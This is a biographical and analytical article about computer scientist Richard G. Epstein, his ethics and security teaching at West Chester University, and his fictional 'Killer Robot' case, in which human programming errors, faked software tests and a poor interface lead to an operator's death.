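# Richard G. Epstein, computer scientist and author of "The Case of the Killer Robot"

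## Epstein's career and his teaching at West Chester University

Richard G. Epstein is a computer scientist who taught at West Chester University of Pennsylvania and wrote fiction for use in computing courses. His best-known work, "The Case of the Killer Robot", consists of invented news reports and interviews about an industrial robot that kills its operator because of faulty software. Epstein later expanded it into a book and wrote stories and plays about artificial intelligence.

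The Killer Robot material draws on software engineering and computer ethics, and Epstein writes in his introduction to *The Case of the "Killer Robot"* that he aims to raise issues in both. Software engineering is the organised work of specifying, designing, building, testing and maintaining software. Computer ethics is the study of moral questions raised by making and using computers, such as safety, privacy and professional duty. In a synopsis for the Online Ethics Center, a library of teaching cases, Epstein and Melamed (*Case of the Killer Robot*) list topics including software testing, user interfaces, team dynamics, the nature of requirements (the statement of what a program must do), software theft and privacy. The story raises both the engineering question of how a fatal error got past the tests and the ethical question of who should answer for the death.

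Epstein wrote for computing students, but people outside the field can follow his work. A reviewer for Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation, said they knew nothing about programming but found Epstein's teaching pieces extremely entertaining. The reviewer also reported that Epstein taught computer science, software engineering, and computer security and ethics.

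### Education and posts

Epstein received his doctorate in computer and information sciences from Temple University in Philadelphia in 1988, according to *Richard Epstein*, an undated biography on the website of Metanexus, an organisation devoted to science and religion. The earliest item in *Richard G. Epstein*, his publication list in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a 1987 paper with Robert M. Aiken and two others on retraining high school teachers to teach computer science.

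His dissertation had nothing to do with ethics. Its title was "Informatics Calculus: A Graphical, Functional Query Language for Information Resource Systems", and its subject was how people get answers out of a database. Epstein (1989), in *A Graphical Query Language for Hypertext Database Systems*, explained the idea with a small database of American states. The user builds a question out of rectangular tiles, each of which stands for a function. Placing one tile below another applies the second function to the result of the first, and placing tiles side by side collects their values together. To find the northeastern states with a Democratic governor, the user starts with a tile for STATES and puts two conditions beneath it. The system then keeps each state X for which

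REGION(X) = "NORTHEAST" and PARTY(GOVERNOR(X)) = "DEMOCRATIC"

and returns NAME(X), NAME(GOVERNOR(X)) and AGE(GOVERNOR(X)). The user never has to write the formulas, because the arrangement of the tiles expresses them. A year later Epstein (1990), in *Nassi-Shneiderman Diagrams and TableTalk*, renamed the language TableTalk and proposed joining it to an existing style of program diagram, so that people could write whole applications with it. It was still largely a design on paper, and someone at Temple was programming a small part of it.

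Both of those papers list Epstein at George Washington University in Washington, D.C., in its department of statistics and computer and information systems. *The TableTalk query language*, a 1991 journal article, gives his address as the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science at West Chester, so he moved in about 1990 or 1991. The dblp list has no work on query languages after 1991. From then on, its entries are mostly about teaching, starting with "A Liberal Arts Software Engineering Course" (1991) and continuing with papers on teaching beginners object-oriented programming, which organises a program around units that combine data with the operations on them. The first Killer Robot publications in the list date from 1994.

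Metanexus lists his interests as software engineering, computer ethics, computer security, and the social and spiritual implications of computing. In 2004 he gave two papers at a symposium on technology and society, "Software development as spiritual metaphor" and "Demons in the IT workplace". In 2008 he published two more on bringing security into software engineering courses. One dealt with agile processes, in which programmers build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go.

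These sources do not show when Epstein joined or left West Chester University. The university's undated catalogue page, *Computer Science*, lists him as one of the department's two full professors. The page must date from 2012 or later, since it includes Richard Burns, who joined the department that year. It gives Epstein's Temple doctorate but no earlier degree, and the Metanexus biography also omits his earlier degrees. Epstein was no longer on the staff by July 2026, when the university's *Faculty Index* listed him neither among the current faculty nor among the emeriti, the retired professors who keep their title. James Fabrey, the other full professor on the catalogue page, is listed among the emeriti. The index gives a year of appointment for each current faculty member, but it has no entry for Epstein.

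Epstein can be confused with Richard A. Epstein, a legal scholar, and Ron Epstein, who taught at San Francisco State University. The computer scientist sometimes signed himself Richard Gary Epstein. That name appears on both the early database papers and a 1995 paper about the Killer Robot, which confirms that the same man wrote them.

### Why teach ethics and security together

Epstein described a course combining ethics and security in *An ethics and security course for students in computer science and information technology* (2006), a three-page paper for SIGCSE, a conference on computer science education. The title fits the course that West Chester lists as CSC301. In June 2006, he and seven co-authors from five universities presented a longer argument for teaching ethics to security students, *A Framework for Information Security Ethics Education* (Dark, Epstein and colleagues, 2006).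 This paper was written for colleges in general and does not describe the West Chester course. Because it has eight authors, no particular idea in it can be credited to Epstein alone, but it explains in detail the reasoning he put his name to.

Dark and colleagues began from the observation that people who work in security regularly have to make ethical judgments, and that programs to train them were growing fast. Some attackers are malicious, but others want to prove their skill, take up a dare from friends, or copy music they believe they have a right to. Dark and colleagues had also noticed that many students could not defend their views of right and wrong. Students said things like "everybody else is doing it", or assumed that because the technology was new, the moral rules must have changed too. Dark and colleagues wanted them to separate the technical novelty of a problem from the underlying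 moral question, which is often an old one. This approach is in some tension with other definitions of the field. An essay in Southern Connecticut State University's *Teaching Computer Ethics* begins from the premise that computers are a special technology and raise some special ethical issues.

They proposed that a class should examine any topic, such as privacy or software piracy, along four "dimensions":

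- The ethical dimension applies three theories. Virtue ethics looks at a person's character, utilitarianism at the total good or harm that results, and deontology at whether the person acted from duty.
- The security dimension covers the technical facts, including the weaknesses in a system and how attackers have exploited them.
- The solutions dimension covers remedies. For piracy these include disguising program code so that it is harder to copy, copyright law, professional codes of ethics, and shared collections that are free for anyone to use.
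- The moral development dimension turns to the students' own beliefs, and asks them to defend, question and perhaps rebuild them.

The account of the theories is brief and imprecise in one place. The authors present Immanuel Kant's Categorical Imperative as the rule to treat others as you would have them treat you. That is the Golden Rule, which Kant said could not replace his principle. Their worked example uses a better version, in which students ask whether an act would be harmful if everyone did it.

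In the example, Steven, a student with a good record, breaks into a university computer that holds personnel and financial records. He calls it a prank meant to show that the system was not hacker-proof. The authors took the case from a textbook and complicated it by having Steven get in through the computer of the Provost, a senior administrator who had broken the university's rule about logging off at night.

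For the utilitarian analysis, students weigh the harm that break-ins do to their victims against Steven's claim that he helped the university by exposing a flaw. For deontology, they consider how Steven would react if someone hacked his own machine, and whether their verdict would change if the target had been a spammer. For virtue ethics, they discuss whether a prank is a good enough motive, and whether someone with better motives should still have asked permission first. The class then takes the position of the network administrator and considers how hard he or she must press university leaders who dismiss a security warning, and how much of his or her own standing to risk. Students also compare the punishments that Steven and the Provost deserve. Finally, the instructor can ask them whether the act would still be wrong if Steven had broken no law or policy.

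This last step explains why Dark and colleagues did not think lectures were enough. They held that students have to construct their moral beliefs for themselves, and that a teacher can only set up situations that challenge those beliefs. Their suggested exercises include role playing, short videos, a mock jury trial for a computer crime, a speech to a congressional committee, and an "ethical cyberwill", in which students describe how they would like cyberspace to improve human life. Several resemble the invented newspapers and plays Epstein was already using.

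The authors propose the framework but report no trial of it with students. Some of its predictions would be easy to test. For instance, they suggest having students list every file on their own computers and imagine a thief going through them. They expect that a class will sympathise with the victims if it does this before the Steven case, and may be more inclined to defend a fellow student if it does it afterwards.

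### What CSC301 covered

West Chester University's *CSC301 Syllabus* names Epstein as the instructor of "Computer Security I", a three-credit course required by the computer science program. Its prerequisite was the third course in the introductory computer science sequence. The syllabus is undated but probably from around 2010 or later, because it includes "advanced persistent threats" (long-running intrusions by skilled and well-funded attackers), a term that came into wide use around then.

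Instead of a textbook, students read articles from three professional periodicals, *IEEE Security and Privacy*, *IEEE Computer* and *Communications of the ACM*, through the digital libraries of computing's two main professional societies. This suits a subject in which printed books date quickly, though the syllabus includes no reason for the choice.

The topics ran from privacy, computer crime and intellectual property to malware, including botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Students also studied:

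- social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past a system's defences
- the user as "the weakest link"
- mobile devices and cloud computing
- biometrics, the identification of people by physical traits such as fingerprints
- computer immunology, which models computer defences on the body's immune system
- information warfare, or cyberwar

The official description of CSC301 calls it an introduction to security and its "ethical underpinnings", but security took up most of the course. The syllabus classes only three of the fourteen listed topics (privacy, computer crime and intellectual property) as computer ethics. Students were to gain a "broad" understanding of those three topics and a "deep" one of threats such as identity theft and how to protect themselves. The topic list includes none of the three moral theories in the 2006 framework, nor the danger of badly made software,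 which is the subject of the Killer Robot. Epstein may have covered either in class without listing it. Judging by the syllabus, though, the course's ethics concerned the misuse of computers more than the duties of programmers.

### The student news blogs

According to West Chester University's *Student News Blogs*, a page from about 2014, students in CSC301 could choose as a project to keep a blog on breaking stories in computer security and computer ethics. They posted two items a week, writing their own version of each story and linking to their sources. A student who did this for a semester would have had to follow the field closely and explain technical events in plain words. In the Killer Robot, by contrast, students read fictional journalism about an invented accident.

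The project was optional, and the page has no figures on how many students chose it or what they learned. It lasted at least several years. Dafan Zhang kept a news blog in fall 2009, and three student blogs were running in spring 2014. In 2010 Epstein and Zhang presented a paper together in Baltimore at the Colloquium for Information Systems Security Education. Epstein and his co-authors had proposed their ethics framework at the same conference series four years earlier.

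## Who was responsible for the death in the Killer Robot scenario

The Killer Robot scenario consists of seven newspaper articles, one journal article and one magazine interview. Silicon Techtronics, a young company, builds the Robbie CX30 robot and sells it to Cybernetics, Inc., where Bart Matthews, the robot's operator and a father of three, dies. Epstein releases the facts slowly, so students who reach a verdict after the first article have to reconsider it several times.

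### The indictment and the programming error

The story opens with a prosecutor, Jane McMurdock, indicting the programmer Randy Samuels for manslaughter. The robot's arm had swung violently, striking Matthews and throwing him against a wall. McMurdock says she has a "smoking gun": the handwritten formulas that the project's physicist gave Samuels to program, which Samuels misread.

There are three formulas on a sheet of yellow legal paper, one each for the arm's east-west, north-south and up-down motion. Bill Park, a physics professor, compares them with Samuels's code and sees the mistake at once. Samuels took the dots over the letters for bars. In physics a dot over a variable usually means its rate of change over time, and a bar means its average:

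ẏ = dy/dt

ȳ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

He did the same with x and z, so the program used averages where it needed derivatives. Epstein does not print the formulas or the code, but a small example shows how the two quantities differ. Suppose the arm's position along one axis is 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres at successive seconds. The position changes at a steady 1 metre per second and averages 1.5 metres. If the arm then stops at 3 metres, the rate of change falls to zero but the average keeps rising. A program that used the average as the rate of change would treat the motionless arm as moving. Correcting for that motion could plausibly set the arm swinging, though the scenario does not describe this step.

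Park declares Samuels "guilty as hell". Nobody in the nine documents asks about the physicist, who supplied handwritten safety-critical formulas, in which a dot and a short bar are easy to confuse. Park's quick diagnosis matters later in the story because it suggests that anyone could have found the fault by showing the code to a physicist.

### Pressure from management and relations within the team

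The next article is about Samuels's managers. In June the robot software was six months behind schedule. Ray Johnson, the head of the Robotics Division, told the project manager, Sam Reynolds, to finish by January 1 or "heads would roll". The division had lost money since its founding six years earlier and would not survive if the CX30 failed. Johnson also brought in twenty more programmers over Reynolds's objections. Most of them knew nothing about robots, and they spent six months reading manuals. Johnson told staff who wanted more time that robotics software did not have to be any purer than Ivory Snow, a soap that is 99 and 44/100 per cent pure. He called this his "Ivory Snow Theory".

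None of this explains how Samuels misread the formulas. He might have mistaken a dot for a bar even with a year to spare, and no document suggests that he did it because he was in a hurry. The pressure matters more in explaining whether anyone looked for the mistake and what the managers would do if someone found it.

The third article counts against Samuels. His co-workers describe him as a "prima donna" who could not take criticism. At a code review, where colleagues read through the program that later failed, one of three readers told him that part of it was inefficient. Samuels shouted obscenities, walked out and never returned. The co-worker who tells the story adds that the inefficiency had nothing to do with the accident, and that Samuels eventually adopted the faster method. But the review was also a chance for the three readers to check the code against the formulas, and Samuels's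 behaviour made it harder for them to raise doubts. This adds somewhat to his blame, but a bad temper does not amount to manslaughter. Another colleague remembers him as eager to help and says he once spent nearly five days solving a problem for her.

Samuels kept a banner on his wall that read "You give me the specification and I'll give you the computation." Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist at East Tennessee State University, attacked this attitude in a 2001 article reprinted in *Computer Ethics* (Weckert, 2007). Gotterbarn argued that universities train programmers to treat their work like a crossword puzzle, with no responsibility beyond solving it. He described a real programmer whose software moved an X-ray machine up and down a pole, accurately and as specified. A technician told a patient to get off the table and then sent the machine down to table height. The patient had not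 heard, and the machine crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn thought that a programmer who had considered the people around the machine might have required an extra confirmation before it moved down to table height. Samuels did worse in one respect, because his code did not meet the specification.

### The waterfall model and Jan Anderson's dismissal

The fourth article describes a quarrel at the start of the project over how to organise it. Reynolds wanted the waterfall model, in which a project goes through requirements, design, coding, testing, and finally delivery and maintenance, in that order. Developers have little opportunity to return to an earlier stage, and users do not try the system until very late. The alternative was prototyping, in which developers build a rough working version early and let users try it until everyone agrees on what the system should do.

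Reynolds had spent three decades on business data processing, where the waterfall model had served him well. The company's president, Michael Waterson, had moved him to robotics three weeks earlier, after the previous manager died in a skydiving accident. The move was cheaper than hiring someone from outside, but Johnson had advised against it. Jan Anderson, a programmer experienced in user interfaces, protested in a memo that operators would have to interact constantly with the robot and that the interface "cannot be designed as an afterthought". Reynolds fired her about two weeks later. In his own narration in *Introduction and Cast of Characters*, Epstein attributes her dismissal to her honesty.

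Anderson goes too far in telling the newspaper that the project "was doomed long before Samuels misinterpreted those formulas". Operators who tried a prototype would probably have discovered how hard it was to stop the robot, but they would not necessarily have discovered a wrong formula in the program. The choice of method does little to reduce Samuels's blame for the error, but it helps explain why the error could kill someone. Matthews was the first operator to use a CX30 in a factory. The team also lost its most vocal advocate for operators when Anderson was dismissed, and the dismissal is unlikely to have encouraged anyone else to object.

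### The contract

*Silicon Techtronics Promised To Deliver a Safe Robot* introduces a group of programmers who campaign for Samuels. Their spokesperson, Ruth Witherspoon, presents parts of the requirements document, which served as the contract with Cybernetics. Silicon Techtronics had promised that the robot would "cause no bodily injury to the human operator", even in exceptional conditions such as violent motion. In an emergency, the operator would be able to type a series of codes to stop the robot well before it could hurt anyone.

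The company had also promised forty hours of training and a test that every operator had to pass. Operators at Cybernetics said in sworn statements that the training lasted about eight hours and barely covered dangerous conditions. Witherspoon says employees considered the test a joke. Another operator swore that nobody had told her or her colleagues that the arm could swing violently.

Witherspoon's best point is that part of the safety system worked. The bad values from Samuels's program triggered the exceptional condition for violent arm motion, and a warning appeared on the operator's screen. Samuels's error alone was therefore not enough to kill Matthews, and the interface, the training or both must also have failed. Witherspoon also claims that the contract clears Samuels, but that does not follow. A contract sets out what the company owes its customer. Silicon Techtronics can be liable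 under it without this excusing an employee whose carelessness contributed to the death.

She also suspects collusion between the company and the prosecutor. The newspaper confirms that Waterson made several large contributions to McMurdock's re-election campaign. Those contributions are a reason to question why McMurdock charged only the programmer, but they have no bearing on what Samuels did.

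### The interface

The journal article is by Horace Gritty, a specialist in user interfaces, who examines the robot's console on a simulator. He tests it against the "eight golden rules" of Ben Shneiderman, a real computer scientist. The rules include consistency, informative feedback, easy reversal of actions and a low burden on the user's memory. Gritty finds that the console breaks all eight. Using police photographs and the system log, he reconstructs the last minutes of Matthews's life:

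- 10:22:30. The message "ROBOT DYNAMICS INTEGRITY ERROR - 45" appears in green and without a sound. Every other error comes with a sound, and everywhere else in the system green means that things are going normally. Matthews does not notice it.
- 10:24:00. The robot's motion becomes violent enough for him to see.
- 10:24:05. He notices the message but does not know what it means. He tries the general emergency stop, which takes six menu choices. The keyboard's NUM LOCK is on, so the keys that should move the cursor are producing digits, and none of his choices register.
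- 10:24:45. The robot turns towards the console and corners him. At about this time he starts looking up the error in a four-volume manual.
- 10:25:00. The robot reaches him as he tries the emergency stop again.

Matthews died 55 seconds after noticing the message. A sound at 10:22:30 could have given him two and a half minutes, and a single emergency button might have saved him even without the extra time. Gritty concludes that the interface designer was "the more guilty party". But he never names a designer, and Anderson reports that Reynolds considered any formal study of the interface a waste of time, so whoever designed the console may have had little chance to do it properly.

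Epstein makes Gritty a comic figure who boasts of his expertise and publishes with a firm called Vanity Press. Epstein also makes fun of the experts' tendency to find the cause in their own subject. The psychologist blames Samuels's personality, the interface specialist blames the interface, and, in a later article, a professor of software engineering blames the testing. Each may be right about one cause without having shown that it was the main one.

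The combination of faults is realistic. In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist describes how a radiation therapy machine killed two patients because of software bugs, a poor interface and an obscure error message. The machine also failed to shut down permanently after detecting that something was badly wrong.

### The faked tests

*Software Engineer Challenges Authenticity of "Killer Robot" Software Tests* shows that someone at Silicon Techtronics knew about the error, which the scenario had left open until then. Waterson has asked Wesley Silber, a professor of software engineering, to review the company's testing. One of Silber's graduate students, Sandra Henderson, runs the fatal code through the company's two sets of tests. "Black box" tests check whether a program produces the right outputs, without regard to how it works inside. "White box" tests use knowledge of the code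 to make sure every statement in it runs at least once. Many of her results differ from those in the company's records. Silber says honest testing would have prevented the death.

The explanation comes from employees' e-mail that Max Worthington, the company's head of security, had secretly monitored for Waterson and now gives to the press. Cindy Yardley, a software tester, had found that Samuels's program gave wrong results. Johnson told her to fake the records, saying that the robot was safe because the operator could always stop it, and that everyone in the division would lose their jobs if she refused. She ran a simulation in place of the real program and recorded a success a few days before the company shipped the robot.

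This changes the case against Johnson more than any other evidence. He knew the program was faulty, shipped it and hid the fault. He also had no good basis for his confidence in the interface. In an e-mail to Reynolds, he concedes that it would be good to measure how long an operator needs to stop the robot, but says there is no time. The evidence also counts against Reynolds. His lawyer says that he and others were "well aware" of something wrong with the software that controlled the arm's motion. Johnson told Yardley to keep the faking from Reynolds, so Reynolds may have known about the fault but not the false records.

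The e-mails contain evidence both for and against Samuels. His lawyer says that he handed in his code expecting others to test it thoroughly, and learned only from Silber's report that they might not have. This may well be true, since Yardley asked Johnson whether they should tell Samuels about the simulation, and Johnson's reply ignored the question. But Samuels knew that his program gave wrong results. He wrote to Yardley that he had checked the formula "over and over again" and could not find the problem. He also admitted that he had copied five functions from a commercial statistics package, and asked her to tell nobody. A statistics package is a natural source of code for computing averages, so the copying may be connected to the error, although no character in the scenario suggests this.

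Samuels's worst failing may therefore have come after the misreading. He knew that his program for moving a heavy robot arm was wrong but did not understand why, and he could have taken it back to the physicist who wrote the formulas. Yardley, Reynolds or Johnson could have done the same. Johnson told Yardley that a corrected version would be ready in about six months, but Park needed only to look at the code to see the error.

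### Harry Yoder's answer

The last document is an interview with Harry Yoder, a professor of computer technology and ethics. When the reporter asks who is responsible for the death, Yoder recalls a Talmudic rule that a rabbi taught him. If someone sheds innocent blood in a town, its leaders must go to the edge of the town and perform an act of penance, in addition to any punishment for the killer. Yoder thinks the leaders of Silicon Techtronics should likewise have accepted responsibility from the beginning.

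He calls the company "a sick organization". He says management created the sickness and employees who made bad ethical choices added to it. He calls this a feedback loop, in which a company can bring out the worst in its employees and they can make the company worse. He then goes through the main people one by one.

- Waterson put an unsuitable manager in charge, threatened people's jobs and spied on their e-mail.
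- Johnson pressured Yardley into lying. Yoder asks why Johnson needed false tests if he really believed the robot was safe. He would accept the Ivory Snow Theory only if the company told customers about the bugs it knew of.
- Yardley lied to save her colleagues' jobs, but she may also have had her own career in mind. Yoder applies five informal tests from a real textbook, such as whether she would tell her mother or a television audience what she had done, and says that she fails all of them.
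- Samuels stole software, and he probably lacked the knowledge of physics that his job required. Yoder calls this lack of knowledge a direct cause of the accident.

Yoder doubts that the prosecutor can convict Samuels, because he understands manslaughter to require recklessness. He thinks her best chance would be to show that Samuels deliberately hid his ignorance of physics. Yoder does not discuss the e-mail in which Samuels admits that his program is giving wrong results, though it seems at least as relevant to recklessness.

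### Whether anyone is left to answer for the death

Yoder separates responsibility from guilt, which he leaves to the courts. He considers a person responsible if his or her actions "helped to cause the incident". This definition is useful to engineers who want to prevent another accident, but it is too broad for deciding whom to blame. Under it, the physicist is partly responsible for the death because of his handwriting, and so is the previous manager because he went skydiving. When the reporter asks about ultimate responsibility, Yoder says that the company and individuals each bear some. He does not say how much, or whose share is the largest.

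*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates a more demanding idea that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of the paper's co-authors, put forward in 1996. People are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Nissenbaum worried that computing would produce more and more harms that nobody would answer for. She identified four barriers to accountability, and the scenario contains versions of at least three.

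One barrier to accountability is what Nissenbaum called "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell who is to blame. Another is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, as Johnson does when he tells his staff that "perfect software is an oxymoron". Large programs do nearly always contain errors, but that doesn't excuse shipping one that a tester has already found. A further barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The newspaper's phrase "killer robot" has some of the same effect. Her last barrier is the software industry's practice of owning programs while disclaiming liability for them. It fits this case less well, because Silicon Techtronics had promised in writing that its robot would be safe.

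Few people in the story accept responsibility. Worthington resigns and releases the e-mails, and Yardley admits what she did once they are public. Samuels sends his condolences through his lawyer. Reynolds's lawyer blames Johnson, whom the newspaper cannot reach. Waterson says his managers misled him and promises dismissals. Gotterbarn noted that once people have settled on someone to blame, nobody else needs to feel accountable. The indictment of Samuels spared his superiors from feeling accountable until Silber's report.

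Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that the ordinary tests of individual responsibility still work inside large organisations. By these tests, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions were among its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Being one of many causes does not make a person responsible for the whole outcome, but it does not excuse them either. Thompson also rejects several common excuses, some of which match those the characters give.

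Yardley could say that if she had refused, Johnson would have found someone else to fake the tests. Thompson argues that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Her fear for her job is a stronger excuse because it narrowed her choices and so reduces her blame, but she could still have refused or told Samuels, as she herself had suggested. Waterson says it never occurred to him that anyone might be evading the tests. Thompson holds that an executive can be responsible without foreseeing a particular act if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. One of Thompson's examples is the risk to safety when people have strong incentives to finish quickly, and Waterson had created such incentives.

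By these tests Johnson bears the most blame. He knew about the fault, deceived others about it and had the power to delay the robot. Pressure from Waterson explains his choice but does not excuse it. Samuels is partly excused because he did not know what the mistake was and probably did not know that the company had shipped it, but he did know there was a mistake. The prosecutor's picture of one careless programmer is therefore not the whole explanation, and a student can think both that a jury should acquit Samuels and that he did wrong.

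Thompson would also examine the design of the organisation, not just the individuals. He proposes assigning particular people to watch for structural faults, so that it is clear whom to blame if they ignore one. They need to be both knowledgeable and independent, and he admits that these requirements can conflict. At Silicon Techtronics, for example, Worthington could read everyone's e-mail, but he worked for Waterson. Silber had the expertise, but he and his university had business ties with the company, and he became involved only after Matthews had died.

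The scenario ends before Samuels's trial. Yoder mentions a poll in which 79% of people favour acquittal. The fictional president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a real professional society, has called for an investigation of any members at Silicon Techtronics who may have broken its code of ethics. That investigation could consider several employees together, whereas the prosecutor has charged only Samuels, but Epstein does not say what it finds.

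## How the scenario became a book and a teaching text

The copyright notice on the Killer Robot scenario is dated 1989 and 1994. Epstein was still at George Washington University in 1989, so he probably wrote the first version before he moved to West Chester. The notice doesn't show what he changed between those years. Epstein uses the notice to allow colleges and universities to copy the text for classroom teaching and to require his written permission for any other purpose. Teachers could therefore use the scenario for free, and Epstein kept the right to sell an expanded version.

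### Why Epstein taught with invented documents

In January 1994, Epstein presented his method in a paper, *The Use of Computer Ethics Scenarios in Software Engineering Education* (Epstein, 1994), at a conference on software engineering education in San Antonio, Texas. Three years earlier, a joint task force of computing's two main professional societies had published a model curriculum, Computing Curricula 1991, which called on undergraduate programs to introduce students to computer ethics. Epstein was one of its fourteen authors. In the abstract of the 1994 paper, he offers the scenario as a new way to meet that requirement, because one set of documents teaches ethics and introduces ideas from software engineering and user interface design. He was already using the scenario as the starting point for an undergraduate software engineering course.

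Students meet each technical principle together with an example of what can happen when people ignore it. The principles come largely from well-known books that Epstein cites in the paper. Frederick Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In the story, Johnson adds twenty programmers to a late project and they contribute nothing. Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) is the source of "egoless programming", the idea that a program belongs to the whole team and that its author should welcome criticism. A psychologist in the story explains this idea just after Samuels's colleagues describe how he stormed out of a code review.

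Epstein suggests in the scenario's introduction that teachers use the text to bring ethics into a software engineering course, or use it earlier in the degree and in other courses to show students how complicated software development is. He names "when is the software good enough?" as a major question for discussion and wants students to see software development as "a social process". At about 70 pages, the scenario is much longer than a typical textbook case and would probably take several classes. Epstein also warns readers about its humour. For example, he writes in the cast list that the robot "never had an unkind thought about anyone".

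Because the case was invented, Epstein could decide when students learn each fact and show them private e-mail that investigators of a real accident might never obtain. But he also decided what caused the accident, so students may simply look for the lesson he intended. Comic exaggerations, such as a manager presenting an Ivory Snow Theory with slides, make that lesson easier to guess. A teacher could reduce the problem by following the scenario with a real case, such as the Therac-25 accidents.

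### The Wiley book

Epstein returned to the scenario in March 1995 at the SIGCSE conference in Nashville, where he presented *Latest developments in the killer robot computer ethics scenario* (Epstein, 1995). The book that followed kept the scenario's name and added the subtitle *Stories about the Professional, Ethical, and Societal Dimensions of Computing*. According to the book's description at Powell's, an American bookseller, parts of the scenario were already known around the world through the web, and the book included more than 25 complementary articles.

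The same bookseller prints a partial table of contents, which divides the book into "Print Media" and "Broadcast Media". The print section begins with the accident, in "Robot Kills Operator in Grisly Accident", whereas the scenario begins with the indictment. Most of the scenario's articles follow, but the one on the interface now comes before the one on the contract. The new titles in this section include "The Unhealthy Workplace", "A Tale of Two Cities" and "Web of Deception". The broadcast section includes "The Case of the Deadly Data", "The Case of the Virtual Epidemic", "Candid Professor" and "Varieties of Teamwork Experience". Some of these titles suggest that Epstein had moved beyond the robot to other dangers of computing.

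The synopsis also mentions a "trial manuscript", presumably a transcript of Samuels's trial. It would take the plot further than the scenario does, although none of the listed titles refers to it. The book also contained a story about the future. Epstein (2000) recalled in *Stories and Plays about Ethical and Social Implications of AI* that he wrote the AI Stories after a reviewer asked for more like it.

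Three readers praise the book in endorsements printed with its description. Ronald Anderson, who chaired the Association for Computing Machinery's committee on computer ethics, calls it "a milestone in the history of computing". Gerald Ourada, who taught technology management at Maxwell Air Force Base, thinks every senior manager responsible for software should read it. Both men knew the field, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so they do not replace independent scholarly reviews.

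Sources disagree about the book's publication date and length. Schweitzer, a German bookseller, dates it to 10 August 1996, and BookCurl, another bookseller, to 27 November 1996. Both give 304 pages. The Online Ethics Center's page on Epstein also dates the book to 1996, but Epstein cites it as a 1997 book of 242 pages, and a university library in Indonesia catalogues it under 1997. Kennys, an Irish bookseller, lists both page counts.

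All three booksellers give the same ISBN, so separate editions would not explain this. Wiley most likely released the book in the second half of 1996 and printed 1997 as its official date, as publishers often do with books that come out late in the year. That makes 1997 the better year to cite. Epstein's page count is also more convincing than the booksellers', since he presumably took it from the finished book. Their figure of 304 may be an estimate that Wiley sent them before printing.

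### Copies, translations and courses

The free scenario continued to circulate after the book came out. The Online Ethics Center republished all nine documents. A University of Virginia repository dates the Center's author page to 2006, but the text was online by 2002. The week 2 reading for SENG4920, a course at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, was a copy of Epstein's *Killer Robot* printed from the Center's website that year.

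Some of the copies differ. In the original introduction, Epstein says that everyone and everything in the story is fictitious except Carnegie-Mellon and Purdue Universities and the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Jim Foley. *About the Killer Robot Papers*, a page on the website of Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, has a later version of this notice. It omits the two universities and adds that Silicon Valley University, where the story's experts work, is unrelated to any actual institution. The page also cites the 1997 book, so someone was still revising at least the introduction after the book was published.

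A newer web edition was made for the computer science department at Royal Holloway, University of London. According to RHUL's *About this site*, the edition's makers took the text from a copy at North Carolina State University and added portraits of the characters. The faces come from a website that uses the neural network StyleGAN2 to generate photographs of people who do not exist. Nvidia released StyleGAN2 in December 2019, so the edition is probably from 2020 or later. Other colleges may reuse the site's design under an open licence, but Epstein's restriction to classroom use still applies to the story.

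New Mexico State University hosted a copy of the scenario for its course CS 371. Slides from a human-computer interaction course at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville give a better idea of how a teacher might use it. In *Professional Ethics 2*, Jerry Weinberg (not the Weinberg who wrote about egoless programming) reviews the facts of the case and then discusses individual articles. After the article about the quarrel over how to organise the project, he explains software projects in general, the waterfall model and prototyping, then returns to the article. This is close to what Epstein proposed in 1994, which was to use the story to give students a reason to learn the technical material.

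Metanexus' *Epstein, Richard* lists Danish, Italian and Portuguese translations of the 1997 "novel" for distribution on the web. The translators may well have worked from the scenario, though, since it was shorter and already free online.

A few of the pieces in the book are scripts, and Epstein wrote in 2000 that several professors had told him they used them as dramatic readings in computer ethics courses "with great success". These reports are encouraging but second-hand. Epstein does not name the professors or explain what they counted as success, and professors whose readings went badly had less reason to tell him.

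### Whether the method works

Teachers in several countries found the scenario worth assigning, but this is weak evidence that students learned from it. Teachers may have chosen it because it is free and funny and covers several topics at once.

Researchers have seldom measured learning in this field. In *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024) searched the Association for Computing Machinery's main publications on computing education up to August 2022. Of 12,844 publications, 592 used the word "ethics" or a variant of it, and 100 of those described a specific example of teaching it to college students. Sixty-nine of the 100 included an evaluation, but Brown and colleagues counted even a discussion of ordinary course evaluations as one.

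Most of the evaluations measured students' satisfaction, their interest, or how aware they felt of social issues. Tests of what students knew were "rare". Brown and colleagues found four papers that described questionnaires for evaluating ethics teaching, and all four relied on students rating their agreement with statements. Many instructors said that ethics was hard to assess, partly because the questions are open-ended and computing teachers are used to grading against objective criteria.

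The review has no results for the Killer Robot. The reviewers did not search the publication where Epstein's 1994 paper appeared. They did search SIGCSE, where his 1995 paper appeared, but it is not among the 100 papers they included, perhaps because it lacked the specific example of classroom teaching they required. They included only one paper by Epstein, from 2006, about his ethics and security course.

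A typical result shows why self-reports are not enough. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students look for jobs, cites a 2019 finding that 85% of students agreed that a guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the moral issues. Students can become more interested in ethics without getting better at noticing that a test record is false.

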